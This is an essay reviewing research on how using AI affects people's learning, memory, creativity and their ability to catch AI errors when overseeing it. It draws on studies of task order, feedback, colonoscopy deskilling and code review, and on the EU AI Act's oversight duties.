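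But Pritchard also argues, in *Extended Virtue Epistemology*, that intellectual virtues can't be extended in the same way as other parts of thinking. A 2026 conference talk, *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, applies this argument to AI. Even if students come to use AI as naturally as their own memory, and it becomes a real part of how they think, they can't hand over the character traits that make someone a good thinker, such as curiosity and care with evidence. Ruth, for example, would still have to care whether the replies to a chatbot's objections are any good.

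So a person can extend her thinking with AI and stay in control of it, or use the same AI and give up control. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) similarly distinguishes carrying out a task from governing it. Someone who has AI find the facts and write the text still governs the task if she decides what the problem is, what counts as evidence and when to stop. She gives up some of that control if she accepts the AI's framing of the problem, even if she does most of the work by hand. If Ruth had rewritten the whole page in her own words without asking why the point about driving had been given up, she would have done much more of the work but had no more control over the argument.

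This seems a better way to judge AI use than counting how much of the work the person did. Carrigan (2026) likewise objects that calling something "cognitive outsourcing" means assuming that the person learns nothing, which may be true of only some ways of using a model. But control is difficult to measure. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* presents governance as a working concept with no standard measure.

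Control is also of little use to Ruth without some understanding of how cities raise money. She doesn't need to know as much as a transit planner, but she needs to already know enough to recognize a bad answer when the chatbot gives her one.

### When an unaided test is the right one

For routine work that people will always do with AI, it makes sense to test them with AI. If Ruth's job were to turn meeting notes into summaries, her employer would care much more about whether the summaries were accurate than whether she could write them without AI. People can also benefit from methods they can't explain. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, who adopted strategies inspired by the AI program AlphaZero without necessarily understanding why they work.

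Testing people on routine work without AI is still useful if losing the AI would cause serious problems, as in a hospital during an outage. The test should cover the particular task they would have to do unaided. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on AI may well erode specific skills but that basic mental abilities are probably more resilient. They point to research on brain training, in which practice mostly improves the task people practice. A poor score on writing summaries therefore wouldn't show that Ruth had become worse at thinking in general.

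Unaided understanding matters more when someone has to defend an idea or develop it further, though how much more depends on the setting. If the council member's office had emailed its question, Ruth could have spent an hour with the chatbot and sent a good answer that she also understood. On the phone, she would have had to type while the caller waited, then read out an explanation she had never seen and take questions on it. A fair test would let her use the chatbot in both cases, but for the call she could use it only while the caller waited. Neither test would show whether Ruth could spot a problem that nobody had raised, so researchers would also have to ask her to find one.

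The extended mind argument is weakest when the person has to judge the AI's own work. If Ruth asks the chatbot whether its funding plan is sound, it may miss the same problem it missed when writing the plan. Wittgenstein described a similar mistake in *Philosophical Investigations*, where someone buys several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. Letting people use the AI during the test doesn't remove this problem, since Shaw and Nave's participants had access to the chatbot when they accepted its wrong answers.

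Clark and Chalmers could answer that brains have the same limitation. Inga can't confirm the museum's address by remembering it a second time, yet we still count her memory as part of her mind. That is true, but Inga can check the address against the street sign. Ruth needs a similar independent check, such as the city's published budget or a planner who has read the page. Asking a different AI model would help to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Ruth could also do the checking herself if she can work out who pays the sales tax without the chatbot, but only an unaided test would show whether she can.

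## How the order and amount of one's own work change the result

Ruth typed one message and got back a finished page. She could have listed the likely costs herself before asking, told the AI more about what she wanted, or asked it for hints. Researchers have tried versions of all three, and some seem to preserve much more learning than others.

### Thinking before searching

Psychologists first used search engines to test whether it matters if people think before looking things up. In *Answer First or Google First?*, Giebl, Mena and colleagues (2021) asked people to try to solve a problem before consulting Google for the information they needed. Kornell and colleagues had already shown that a wrong guess can help people remember the right answer to a trivia question or the second word of a pair. Giebl and colleagues wanted to know whether trying to solve a problem would likewise help people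 remember what they then found on Google.

Giebl's dissertation, *How to Make the Internet a More Effective Learning Tool* (2023), which includes this experiment and several later ones, concludes that it was. People who thought first remembered more of what they found than people who searched right away. They also remembered more of the relevant material they had learned before the search, perhaps because guessing made them go back over it. If Ruth had tried to guess what free buses would cost, she would have had to think about fares and riders again, which might also have strengthened her memory of her own two reasons.

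People don't usually guess an answer before searching for it unless they are encouraged to. Giebl describes research in which people searched for answers they already knew, even when searching meant getting up or using an outdated device. When offered hints, people said they were more willing to guess first, and guessing still helped them remember.

Someone who reads search results still has to work out what the facts mean for her problem. A chatbot can work that out for her, so someone who asks it first may skip more thinking than someone who searches first.

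### Ideas first, ChatGPT later

Wong and Qiu (2026), in *Think first, ChatGPT later*, gave 196 university students two creative tasks. The first was to improve a product. Some students worked alone, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and some followed a procedure of coming up with their own ideas and then working with ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. In the second task, everyone invented a product without ChatGPT.

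Students who used ChatGPT freely produced the most creative solutions on the first task, but on the second they did no better than those who had worked alone. Students who followed the procedure gained nothing from ChatGPT on the first task but outperformed both other groups on the second.

An earlier experiment, *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), also found that the benefits of unrestricted use don't last. People who used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five days did better than a control group, but lost this advantage as soon as they had to work without it. A month later the two groups were still equally creative, so using ChatGPT apparently had no lasting effect on their creativity, good or bad.

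Wong and Qiu's procedure changed how students used ChatGPT as well as the order of the work. Students who used ChatGPT freely mostly told it to produce solutions, while those who followed the procedure more often asked it to improve their own ideas, which helped explain why their later work was more original. They may also have learned a routine (think of ideas, improve them, evaluate them) that they could follow alone on the next task. To separate these explanations, researchers would need another group that followed the same routine but started from ChatGPT's ideas. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) presents the result only as evidence that what people learn may depend on when and how AI is introduced into a task and whether they try it themselves first.

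### Ten minutes or thirty

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, come closer to isolating the effect of order, because they varied when people had access to a chatbot without telling them how to use it. Their 393 participants each played a city council member. A company that had contaminated the local water offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits, and participants wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept. They worked from seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy.

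Half of the participants had 10 minutes and half had 30. In a pilot study, people without a time limit took about 20 minutes. Within each half, some could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had all seven documents loaded.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment about whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for made-up facts, repetition and writing errors. Afterward, participants summarized as many of the documents as they could from memory, for up to seven points.

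| Chatbot available | Essay, 10 min | Essay, 30 min | Recall, 10 min | Recall, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, the essays of people who had the chatbot early scored 1.94 points higher than those of people who had it late. With 30 minutes, they scored 1.26 points lower. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (when people get the chatbot) depends on another (how much time they have). Its size here is the difference between the two differences:

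$$(5.77 - 4.51) - (1.86 - 3.80) = 1.26 + 1.94 = 3.20.$$

The effect of whether and when people had the chatbot depended on how much time they were given. This interaction across all four groups is statistically strong, but some of the comparisons within it are not. With 10 minutes, having the chatbot early or throughout was reliably better than having it late, but not reliably better than never having it. With 30 minutes, people who started alone tended to do better, but no two groups differed reliably in their essay scores. The abstract's claim that early access "impaired" performance is a little stronger than these results support.

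People who started alone scored 3 to 4 points higher on their essays with 30 minutes than with 10. The difference was only about 1 point for people who started with the chatbot.

Few participants pasted in the chatbot's text, and those who had it from the start mostly used it to summarize or clarify the documents. Yet with 30 minutes instead of 10, they came up with hardly any more arguments of their own, while people who started alone came up with about two more. People who had the chatbot throughout looked at an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people who never had it. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's early answers anchored them, so they explored less afterward.

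People with early access had the chatbot for the first 10 minutes and then worked alone for 20. The late group also had 20 minutes alone, but at the start, and benefited more from them. If Ruth reads a finished page and then thinks hard about the topic, she may not get as far as if she had done the same thinking first.

Working alone first didn't fully protect people's memory. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout recalled about one document fewer than those who never had it. People who had it only late fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group. Zhi and colleagues also tested comprehension by asking whether eight statements about the documents were right or wrong, and found no effect of when people had the chatbot. This test covered facts, so it didn't measure whether someone could find a flaw in an argument.

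Late access also had an advantage over no AI. With 30 minutes, both groups made about the same number of arguments, but people who got the chatbot late wrote less one-sided essays. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer, and after consulting the chatbot they added about two arguments in favor from its answers. Ruth would probably get a similar benefit, since a page she wrote alone might well contain only reasons for free buses.

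Zhi and colleagues also summarize two experiments that compared early and late AI use in other kinds of work. Kumar and colleagues found that students learned more from an AI's explanations of math problems if they had tried the problems first. Qin and colleagues found that writers had more original ideas when they could use an AI only in the second half of a creative writing task than when they could use it throughout.

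### Spelling out the goal

Ruth could also have done some of the thinking when she wrote her request. She gave the AI a conclusion and two reasons and asked for something persuasive, but she didn't say who would read the page or what she wanted that reader to do.

Kewenig and colleagues built an interface in which the AI writes a draft only after users have defined the task and worked on breaking it down. Their 297 participants each wrote two workplace briefs, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on a hybrid-work plan for a client. For the first brief, about half of them had to fill in a panel about the message, the reader, the purpose and the level of detail. A second panel then helped them break the task down by offering ways to analyze the problem, structures for the brief and issues to consider. The other participants used an ordinary chat window for the first brief, and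 everyone used one for the second.

An AI judge scored the briefs from 1 to 4. People who used the panels scored slightly higher on the first brief (*g* = 0.29) and on the second, when they no longer had the panels (*g* = 0.21). Human raters scored a sample of 107 briefs and saw a larger difference, of more than 0.4 points on both the first and second briefs. The human raters saw the headings and layout, which the researchers had removed for the AI judge, and their scores agreed only moderately with the AI's.

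Three days later, 65 percent of the people who had used the panels could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46 percent of the others. For the second brief, the figures were 54 and 38 percent. This is a very easy test, since people can remember writing about a four-day week without being able to defend it. Only about half of the participants (159 people) answered the follow-up survey, and the estimates are so rough that the true effect could be tiny or huge.

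The panels also added about 11 minutes to the time people spent on the first brief, which may be the only reason they remembered its topic better. Time spent on the second brief can't explain its result, since both groups spent about 11 minutes on it. But the researchers gave credit for naming either topic in either answer, so better memory of the first brief could have raised the score for the second.

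People who used the panels rated the work as more demanding (4.7 out of 10, compared with 4.0), the AI as less helpful, and themselves as less in control. On the second brief, 40 percent of all participants pasted in much of the task's wording, even though the best briefs earned a bonus. Those who had used the panels did this nearly as often as the others. Many of them would probably skip the panels if they could.

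Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the experiment. Everyone in it used AI, so it can't show whether planning a request helps people remember almost as well as they would if they had written the brief themselves.

### Feedback and guardrails

A chatbot can also show people how much of the work they are handing over. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested this with 704 people, using fraction problems like those Liu and colleagues used. People practiced on ten problems and then did six more without AI. During practice, the assistant gave guidance by default and complete answers only on request.

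After each practice problem, some participants saw feedback on how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their own practice, along with a suggestion of something to notice on the next problem. The feedback didn't include an instruction to ask for less help. Other participants earned points for correct answers. They got 10 points if they had asked only for guidance or for nothing, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. The points had no cash value.

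| | Practice problems on which people asked for the whole answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with rewards | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The main analysis compared the two groups that got feedback with the two AI groups that did not. Feedback reduced requests for whole answers by about five percentage points and raised unaided scores by about as much. Both results are borderline, since they would have narrowly missed the 5 percent threshold on the more usual two-sided test. The researchers had planned one-sided tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction.

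An unplanned analysis found a larger difference. After asking for a whole answer, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for people with feedback. Feedback hardly changed how many people ever asked for a whole answer (38 percent with feedback alone and 39 percent with neither feedback nor rewards), so it may work mainly by stopping the first request from becoming a habit.

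People who got feedback alone did about as well on the test as those who had practiced without AI. But people who had the AI without feedback didn't do reliably worse than the no-AI group either, so these results don't show that the feedback prevented a loss. Maier and colleagues suggest that people without feedback didn't do reliably worse because the assistant gave whole answers only on request, and fewer than 40 percent of people using it without feedback or rewards ever asked for one. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, 61 percent said they had mainly asked for answers.

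The rewards were less successful. People used the assistant less, but they didn't ask for significantly fewer whole answers, and their test scores were no better. They seem to have avoided the assistant in general, even though asking for hints didn't reduce their reward.

Some chatbots go further and withhold whole answers. Maier and colleagues report that in Bastani and colleagues' trial with high-school students, guardrails that steered students toward hints prevented the drop in exam scores that followed unrestricted use, but these students did no better than those who had practiced without AI. Maier and colleagues also cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and that people get around guardrails when an unrestricted chatbot is available. Ruth isn't taking an exam, so she would probably switch to another chatbot if the first offered her only guiding questions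 about bus budgets.

### Learning from the AI's example

In all of these experiments except the one with rewards, people seemed to benefit from doing more of the thinking themselves. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *Coach not crutch* that people can also learn more while doing less. After a tutorial on professional writing, some people practiced with an AI writing tool and some without. *Learning not cheating* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that those with the tool put in less effort, as measured by time, keystrokes and their own ratings. They still improved more, and wrote better cover letters on a later test without AI.

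Practicing with AI also improved people's writing more than getting feedback from experienced human editors or searching Google for examples and tips. Forecasters had expected the human editors to help more. In another experiment by Lira and colleagues, people who saw a cover letter written by AI but had no chance to practice did as well on the test as people who had practiced with the tool.

This result is a problem for the view that people learn only from what they produce, because the participants who only read a letter produced nothing. It doesn't contradict the generation effect, which concerns memory for particular material, because Lira and colleagues tested a skill. Good cover letters have similar structures, so a reader can learn the pattern and reuse it, as novices do with worked examples. Lira and colleagues did not ask participants to recall the AI's letter or defend what it said.

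Ruth might therefore learn how to write a persuasive page by reading hers. She could see that it states the costs early and follows each objection with an answer, and she could use the same structure for her next page, about library hours. Knowing that structure wouldn't help her explain who pays if a sales tax replaces the fares.

How people read an example probably matters too. Lira and colleagues' participants had just had a tutorial that covered what to look for. The two highest scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment also let the AI write everything, but they then asked it questions about the result, which Ruth never did.

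### Ruth's page, written two ways

Suppose Ruth has 30 minutes. She could ask the AI for the page immediately and spend the remaining time reading and editing it. Or she could spend the first 20 minutes making rough notes on the costs she can think of (lost fares and perhaps extra fuel), the objections she expects (such as crowding), and her reply to each objection. She would then give the AI her notes, ask what she has missed and which replies are weak, and request a finished page. The table compares the probable results.

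| | Asking at once | Asking after a rough attempt | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she has only 10 minutes | Better page | Worse page | Moderate |
| If she has 30 minutes | Good page | Perhaps slightly better | Weak |
| Recalling the costs and objections a week later | Patchy | Better | Moderate |
| Spotting the sales-tax problem | Unlikely | Somewhat more likely | Weak |
| Remembering which points were hers | Fairly good | Possibly worse | Weak |
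| Feeling that the page is hers | Less | More | Moderate |

The prediction about recall has the most research behind it, both Giebl's experiments and decades of work on generating and guessing. But her rough attempt would help most with the points she had tried to think of. If she never considered paratransit, she would still only have read about it. Zhi and colleagues also tested recall within the hour, and people who had the chatbot late did not remember reliably more than those who had it early. AI's effects on memory can last much longer. *When disclosure rules are not enough* describes a randomized trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did worse on a test 45 days later than those who had studied by traditional methods. But that trial compared AI with no AI, so it does not show which order is better.

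The prediction about the sales tax is mostly an inference from the earlier experiments. If Ruth had first tried to answer the crowding objection herself, she could have compared her answer with the AI's and might have noticed that boarding through every door makes no extra room. The same habit would plausibly help her question the funding plan. Nobody has tested whether making a rough attempt helps people find flaws in the argument an AI then writes for them.

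A rough attempt could also make it harder for Ruth to remember which points were hers. If she asked the AI at once, she could easily remember that nearly everything beyond her two reasons came from it. With a rough attempt, the AI would expand some of her ideas and suggest others she had already thought of. People in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment were worst at naming the source of an idea when they and the AI had both worked on it. She can avoid this problem by keeping her notes. Her sense of ownership would probably still benefit, since people who drafted by hand before using AI felt about as much ownership as those who wrote alone.

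Nobody knows how long the attempt has to be. Giebl notes that eight seconds of guessing was enough to help in one of the word-pair experiments. An argument needs longer, but Ruth might get much of the benefit from five minutes. She knows very little about how cities raise money, so she would soon run out of guesses about the funding. She could then learn more by asking the AI to explain its plan.

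## What this means for human oversight of AI

Suppose the council member likes Ruth's page and hires her. An AI now writes the office's budget reports, and Ruth has to approve them. One report puts the cost of free buses at $40 million a year. The AI counted the lost fares and the extra drivers but left out the higher demand for paratransit.

To catch this, Ruth first has to notice that something is wrong, perhaps because the total looks low. Then she has to work out what is missing and why free fares would affect it, and judge whether the missing cost is big enough to matter. Finally, she has to correct the report or refuse to send it.

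| Step | What AI use may weaken | How Ruth could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Memory of the content, and the habit of checking | She has forgotten about paratransit, so the total looks fine |
| Understanding | Comprehension | The total looks low to her, but she can't work out why |
| Judging | Skill, and a realistic sense of what she knows | She can't tell whether the missing cost is $1 million or $20 million |
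| Acting | Ownership, and willingness to work without help | She suspects a mistake but doesn't feel that the report is hers to fix |

Small losses add up because she must complete all four steps to correct a mistake. As a made-up example, if she completed each step 90 percent of the time, she would correct about 66 percent of mistakes (0.9⁴). If AI use lowered her rate of noticing mistakes to 70 percent and left the other steps unchanged, she would correct about 51 percent.

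Remembering which figures came from the AI could also help people notice errors, because they would know which ones to check most carefully. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study often mistook the AI's ideas for their own, but nobody has tested whether people check such ideas less carefully. There is also little evidence about whether people act on the errors they notice. Li and colleagues found that people who used AI drafts were less willing to take responsibility for false information, and Liu and colleagues found that people gave up on more problems after losing access to their AI. Participants in both studies had little at stake, whereas Ruth could lose her job.

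### Searching one's own code for errors

Oertel and colleagues asked participants to find mistakes in their work, which is much closer to oversight than the recall or explanation tested in most experiments. The 35 participants included students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short program alone and another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. The programs removed a line break from the end of a text, turned a percentage into a grade, or calculated an invoice. Everyone had to keep working until their code passed the researchers' tests.

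The researchers then planted four errors in each participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. For example, they changed a number by one or swapped a plus for a minus. The code still looked normal, and participants couldn't run it.

| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with AI | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
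| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modeled time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Found errors that people put down to memory | 59% | 34% | – |
| Markings that were false alarms | 2% | 3% | 13% |

The modeled times, which adjust for differences between tasks and between participants, show that people found errors fastest in code they had written alone. They needed an estimated 22 percent less time per error than with AI-assisted code, though the data are compatible with anything from 1 to 38 percent.

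The AI saved people ten minutes of writing per program and added only thirty seconds of searching, but they missed 20 percent of the errors instead of 11.5 percent. With four errors per program, that is about one additional missed error for every three programs, or roughly half an hour saved for each additional missed error. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a hobby website but far too risky for payroll software.

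Partial involvement was much better than none. When people had prompted the AI, read its answers and fitted its code into a working program, they spent less than half as much time per error as they did with unfamiliar code. This gap is much more certain than the one between AI-assisted and self-written code.

The participants didn't use the time AI saved them to check their work more. Of the 35 participants, 27 ran the tests on the program they made with AI, and 25 ran them on the one they wrote alone. Ten said in interviews that they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one called this "a problem for my future self."

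People also took longer to find errors when more of the AI's lines ended up in their program and when they pasted more of the task description into their prompts. When they did both, the delay was longer than the two effects added together. The participants chose how to work, so those who pasted more and accepted more of the AI's code may have been less interested in the task to begin with.

Oertel and colleagues planted the errors after each participant already had a working program, so someone who remembered writing "less than 10" could spot that the line had changed to "less than 11" without thinking about what it did. An AI's own mistake is there from the start, and remembering the line would only make it look familiar. The researchers acknowledge that they may have measured recall as well as comprehension. If so, the experiment is better evidence of how well people catch errors introduced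 later than of how well they catch the AI's original mistakes.

The small model and short tasks could bias the result either way, partly because a stronger model's code might have been closer to what people expected. Three participants said they understood both kinds of code about equally well but expected a difference in larger programs.

Asking people to approve each change may not help much. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, people who used an agent understood their code less well, even though they saw every proposed edit and a summary of what the agent had done. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code least.

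### What a team no longer knows

No single programmer understands all of a large program, and none has to as long as somebody on the team understands each part. Suppose a program has ten parts and two people know each one. If one person leaves, each part still has at least one person who knows it. But if AI wrote three of the parts and nobody studied them, the team doesn't understand those parts even before anyone leaves. Testing the programmers individually might not reveal this, because each of them could still know several other parts well.

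Oertel and colleagues report that the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls this loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt." They also cite a 22-person focus group that saw it as a risk to the organization, which accepts responsibility for software its staff don't fully understand. The group distinguished this from losing skills, and even an excellent programmer can be responsible for a program she has never read.

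Tavantzis and colleagues, whose review Oertel and colleagues summarize, examined practitioners' writing about cognitive debt. The practitioners reported harder debugging, knowledge scattered across the team and lower productivity. The reviewers also found that the debt can build up unnoticed, particularly when developers accept AI solutions without working out how they function. We can't judge how common the problem is from these reports, because they come from people who already believed they had it. Tavantzis and colleagues call for studies that measure what teams understand.

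### The ironies of automation

Engineers faced a similar problem long before chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered chemical plants and other industrial settings where machines had taken over the routine work, and operators had to watch the machines and step in when something went wrong.

Operators who step in need skills they no longer practice. An experienced operator raises a temperature with a few small adjustments, and the plant settles at the new level. A novice overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent years watching screens may become a novice again. Operators also take over only when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than average.

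Operators who take over an automated plant need to know what it is doing. In manually controlled plants, operators would come in up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process before taking over. An operator responding to a sudden alarm hasn't had that preparation. Similarly, someone who takes over from a coding agent after six hours has to work out what it has already tried.

According to research Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching for something that rarely happens. Alarms can detect the event instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Some companies made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

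Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. If the computer makes decisions faster and takes more into account, the operator can only judge whether those decisions seem acceptable. This applies strongly to Ruth, whose office uses AI because it can draw on more knowledge of budgets than she has.

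The early operators of automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that the plants were relying on skills the next generation would not have. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator. She also observed that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never get to practice.

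Nearly thirty years later, *the ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Bainbridge's argument still rests mostly on reasoning about how industrial plants work and how people learn, and she wrote about physical processes that can go wrong within seconds. Although a programmer can usually stop an agent and take an hour to read its work, her point about lost practice applies to programmers too.

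### Do doctors get worse?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the clinics did examinations with or without the AI depending on the date.

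The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. The data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Nobody assigned the doctors to use AI or not, so something else could have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences between the patients probably remain, and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media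 Centre (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Doctors might find fewer adenomas when they are busier, whether or not they have used AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

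| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors | 28.4% | – | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norwegian doctors, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian doctors, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no reliable change after the AI was gone. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss, because the estimate for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent.

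Both results may also be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and may have got used to relying on it for part of the visual search. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the image less when they had such a system. A habit like that could fade soon after people stop using AI, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary. But overseers usually keep using AI, so a loss that lasts only while they use it would still matter.

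Experts also have to judge the AI's advice while they are using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. Doctors' accuracy fell sharply when an AI made wrong suggestions, and even doctors trained in AI literacy followed wrong advice. In another trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases and doctors without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, yet using it barely improved the doctors' scores. The doctors may have rejected good advice as well as accepting bad advice, and an overseer needs to avoid both mistakes.

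Oversight can also work well. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, doctors who read breast scans with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two doctors read the scans as usual. The AI support also reduced the doctors' reading by 44 percent. Sánchez concludes that AI has helped doctors with well-defined detection tasks, and treats the evidence that they lose unaided skill as only a signal from a single study.

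### Engineers who supervise an AI

Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work. Some worried about a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires checking its code, which takes skills they may lose by using Claude.

Some people said that engineers who debug a hard problem by hand learn how the system works by reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant. They may learn less when Claude goes straight to the problem. A security engineer described one of Claude's suggestions as "really smart in the dangerous way", like a clever idea from a gifted beginner, and only someone with experience would have seen the danger.

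Their colleagues disagreed about how serious this is. One said that trying out ideas faster had helped them learn more. Another accepted that their skills were fading but thought they could get them back if necessary, and a third doubted that programming would ever return to how it was. That last reply is about whether people will need to write code, though, and they may still need to read it critically long after they stop writing it.

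Anthropic's figures are self-reported, and the responses weren't anonymous. People with strong opinions about Claude may also have been more likely to answer. The survey can therefore show that skilled engineers worry about losing the ability to supervise, but not that they have lost it. Some were worried enough to do occasional tasks without Claude, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators.

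According to the company's usage records, the longest run of actions that Claude Code, its coding agent, took without human input rose from about 10 to about 21 between February and August 2025. The number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Each message therefore covered more work, and the engineers had fewer natural points to notice a mistake.

They also asked Claude many of the questions they used to ask each other. One estimated that they now took 80 to 90 percent of their own questions to Claude. About half of those interviewed said they worked with colleagues as much as before. For the others, fewer conversations could mean the team knows less about who understands what, which would add to its cognitive debt.

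### More work than anyone can read

Even a highly skilled overseer has limited time. In 2026, GitHub, which hosts software projects, used AI agents to rewrite the program that runs its Copilot agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite this size wasn't affordable before agents. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, lists GitHub's rewrite among several recent ones by large companies.

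InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, which are batches of changes submitted for approval. Each batch averaged about 6,250 lines. A reviewer who spent two seconds on each line would need three and a half hours for one batch and about 444 hours, or 11 full working weeks, for the whole program. One person could have read everything during the rewrite only by doing almost nothing else, and two seconds isn't long enough to understand a difficult line.

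GitHub used automated tests and human review instead of relying on one reader, and made the changes gradually while continuing to release new versions. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) contrasts the reality with headlines that credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. Those headlines leave out most of this process. The reading time shows why the tests mattered so much.

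OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a project of similar size to GitHub's, in which three engineers directed agents to build about a million lines of code over five months. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day. If each request had about 670 lines, an engineer would have had more than 2,300 lines to read every day, on top of deciding what the agents should do next.

Scientists can face a similar bottleneck. AI can suggest an experiment in seconds, but growing the cells for it still takes weeks, so untested ideas may pile up. A longer backlog isn't necessarily bad, because scientists can choose the most promising ideas from it. But choosing well now means judging more ideas than before.

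### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively. The article's requirements match the four steps fairly well.

| Step | What the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Monitor the system, detect malfunctions and unexpected behavior, and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much |
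| Understanding | Understand what the system can and can't do |
| Judging | Interpret its output correctly |
| Acting | Ignore or reverse its output, decide not to use it, or stop it |

The ability to act is the easiest to provide, since a company can build a stop button. Ruth has always been able to delete the passage on costs. The other steps depend on the person as well as the design, so the AI Act also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It includes no method for checking whether those people are still competent after two years of approving the system's answers.

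The requirement to stay aware of overtrust may also accomplish less than it seems to. The doctors in Sánchez's review had been trained in AI literacy and still followed wrong advice. Someone can know a system's general limitations without understanding a particular answer. Ruth could know that the AI sometimes leaves out costs and still not notice that it has left one out of this answer.

The act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Organizations that must comply should check which date now applies to their systems. Using AI for Ruth's budget reports would probably not count as high-risk, and neither would most of the writing and programming that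 people hand to AI.

### Checking can be easier than producing

Many answers are hard to find but easy to check. A locksmith may need an hour to open a safe, but anyone can see whether the door is open. If AI's work were always this easy to check, it would matter little that Ruth couldn't have written the report herself.

Anthropic's engineers prefer to give Claude work they can check quickly. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work. Some spent more time on a task when they used Claude, partly because they had to understand and clean up code they hadn't written.

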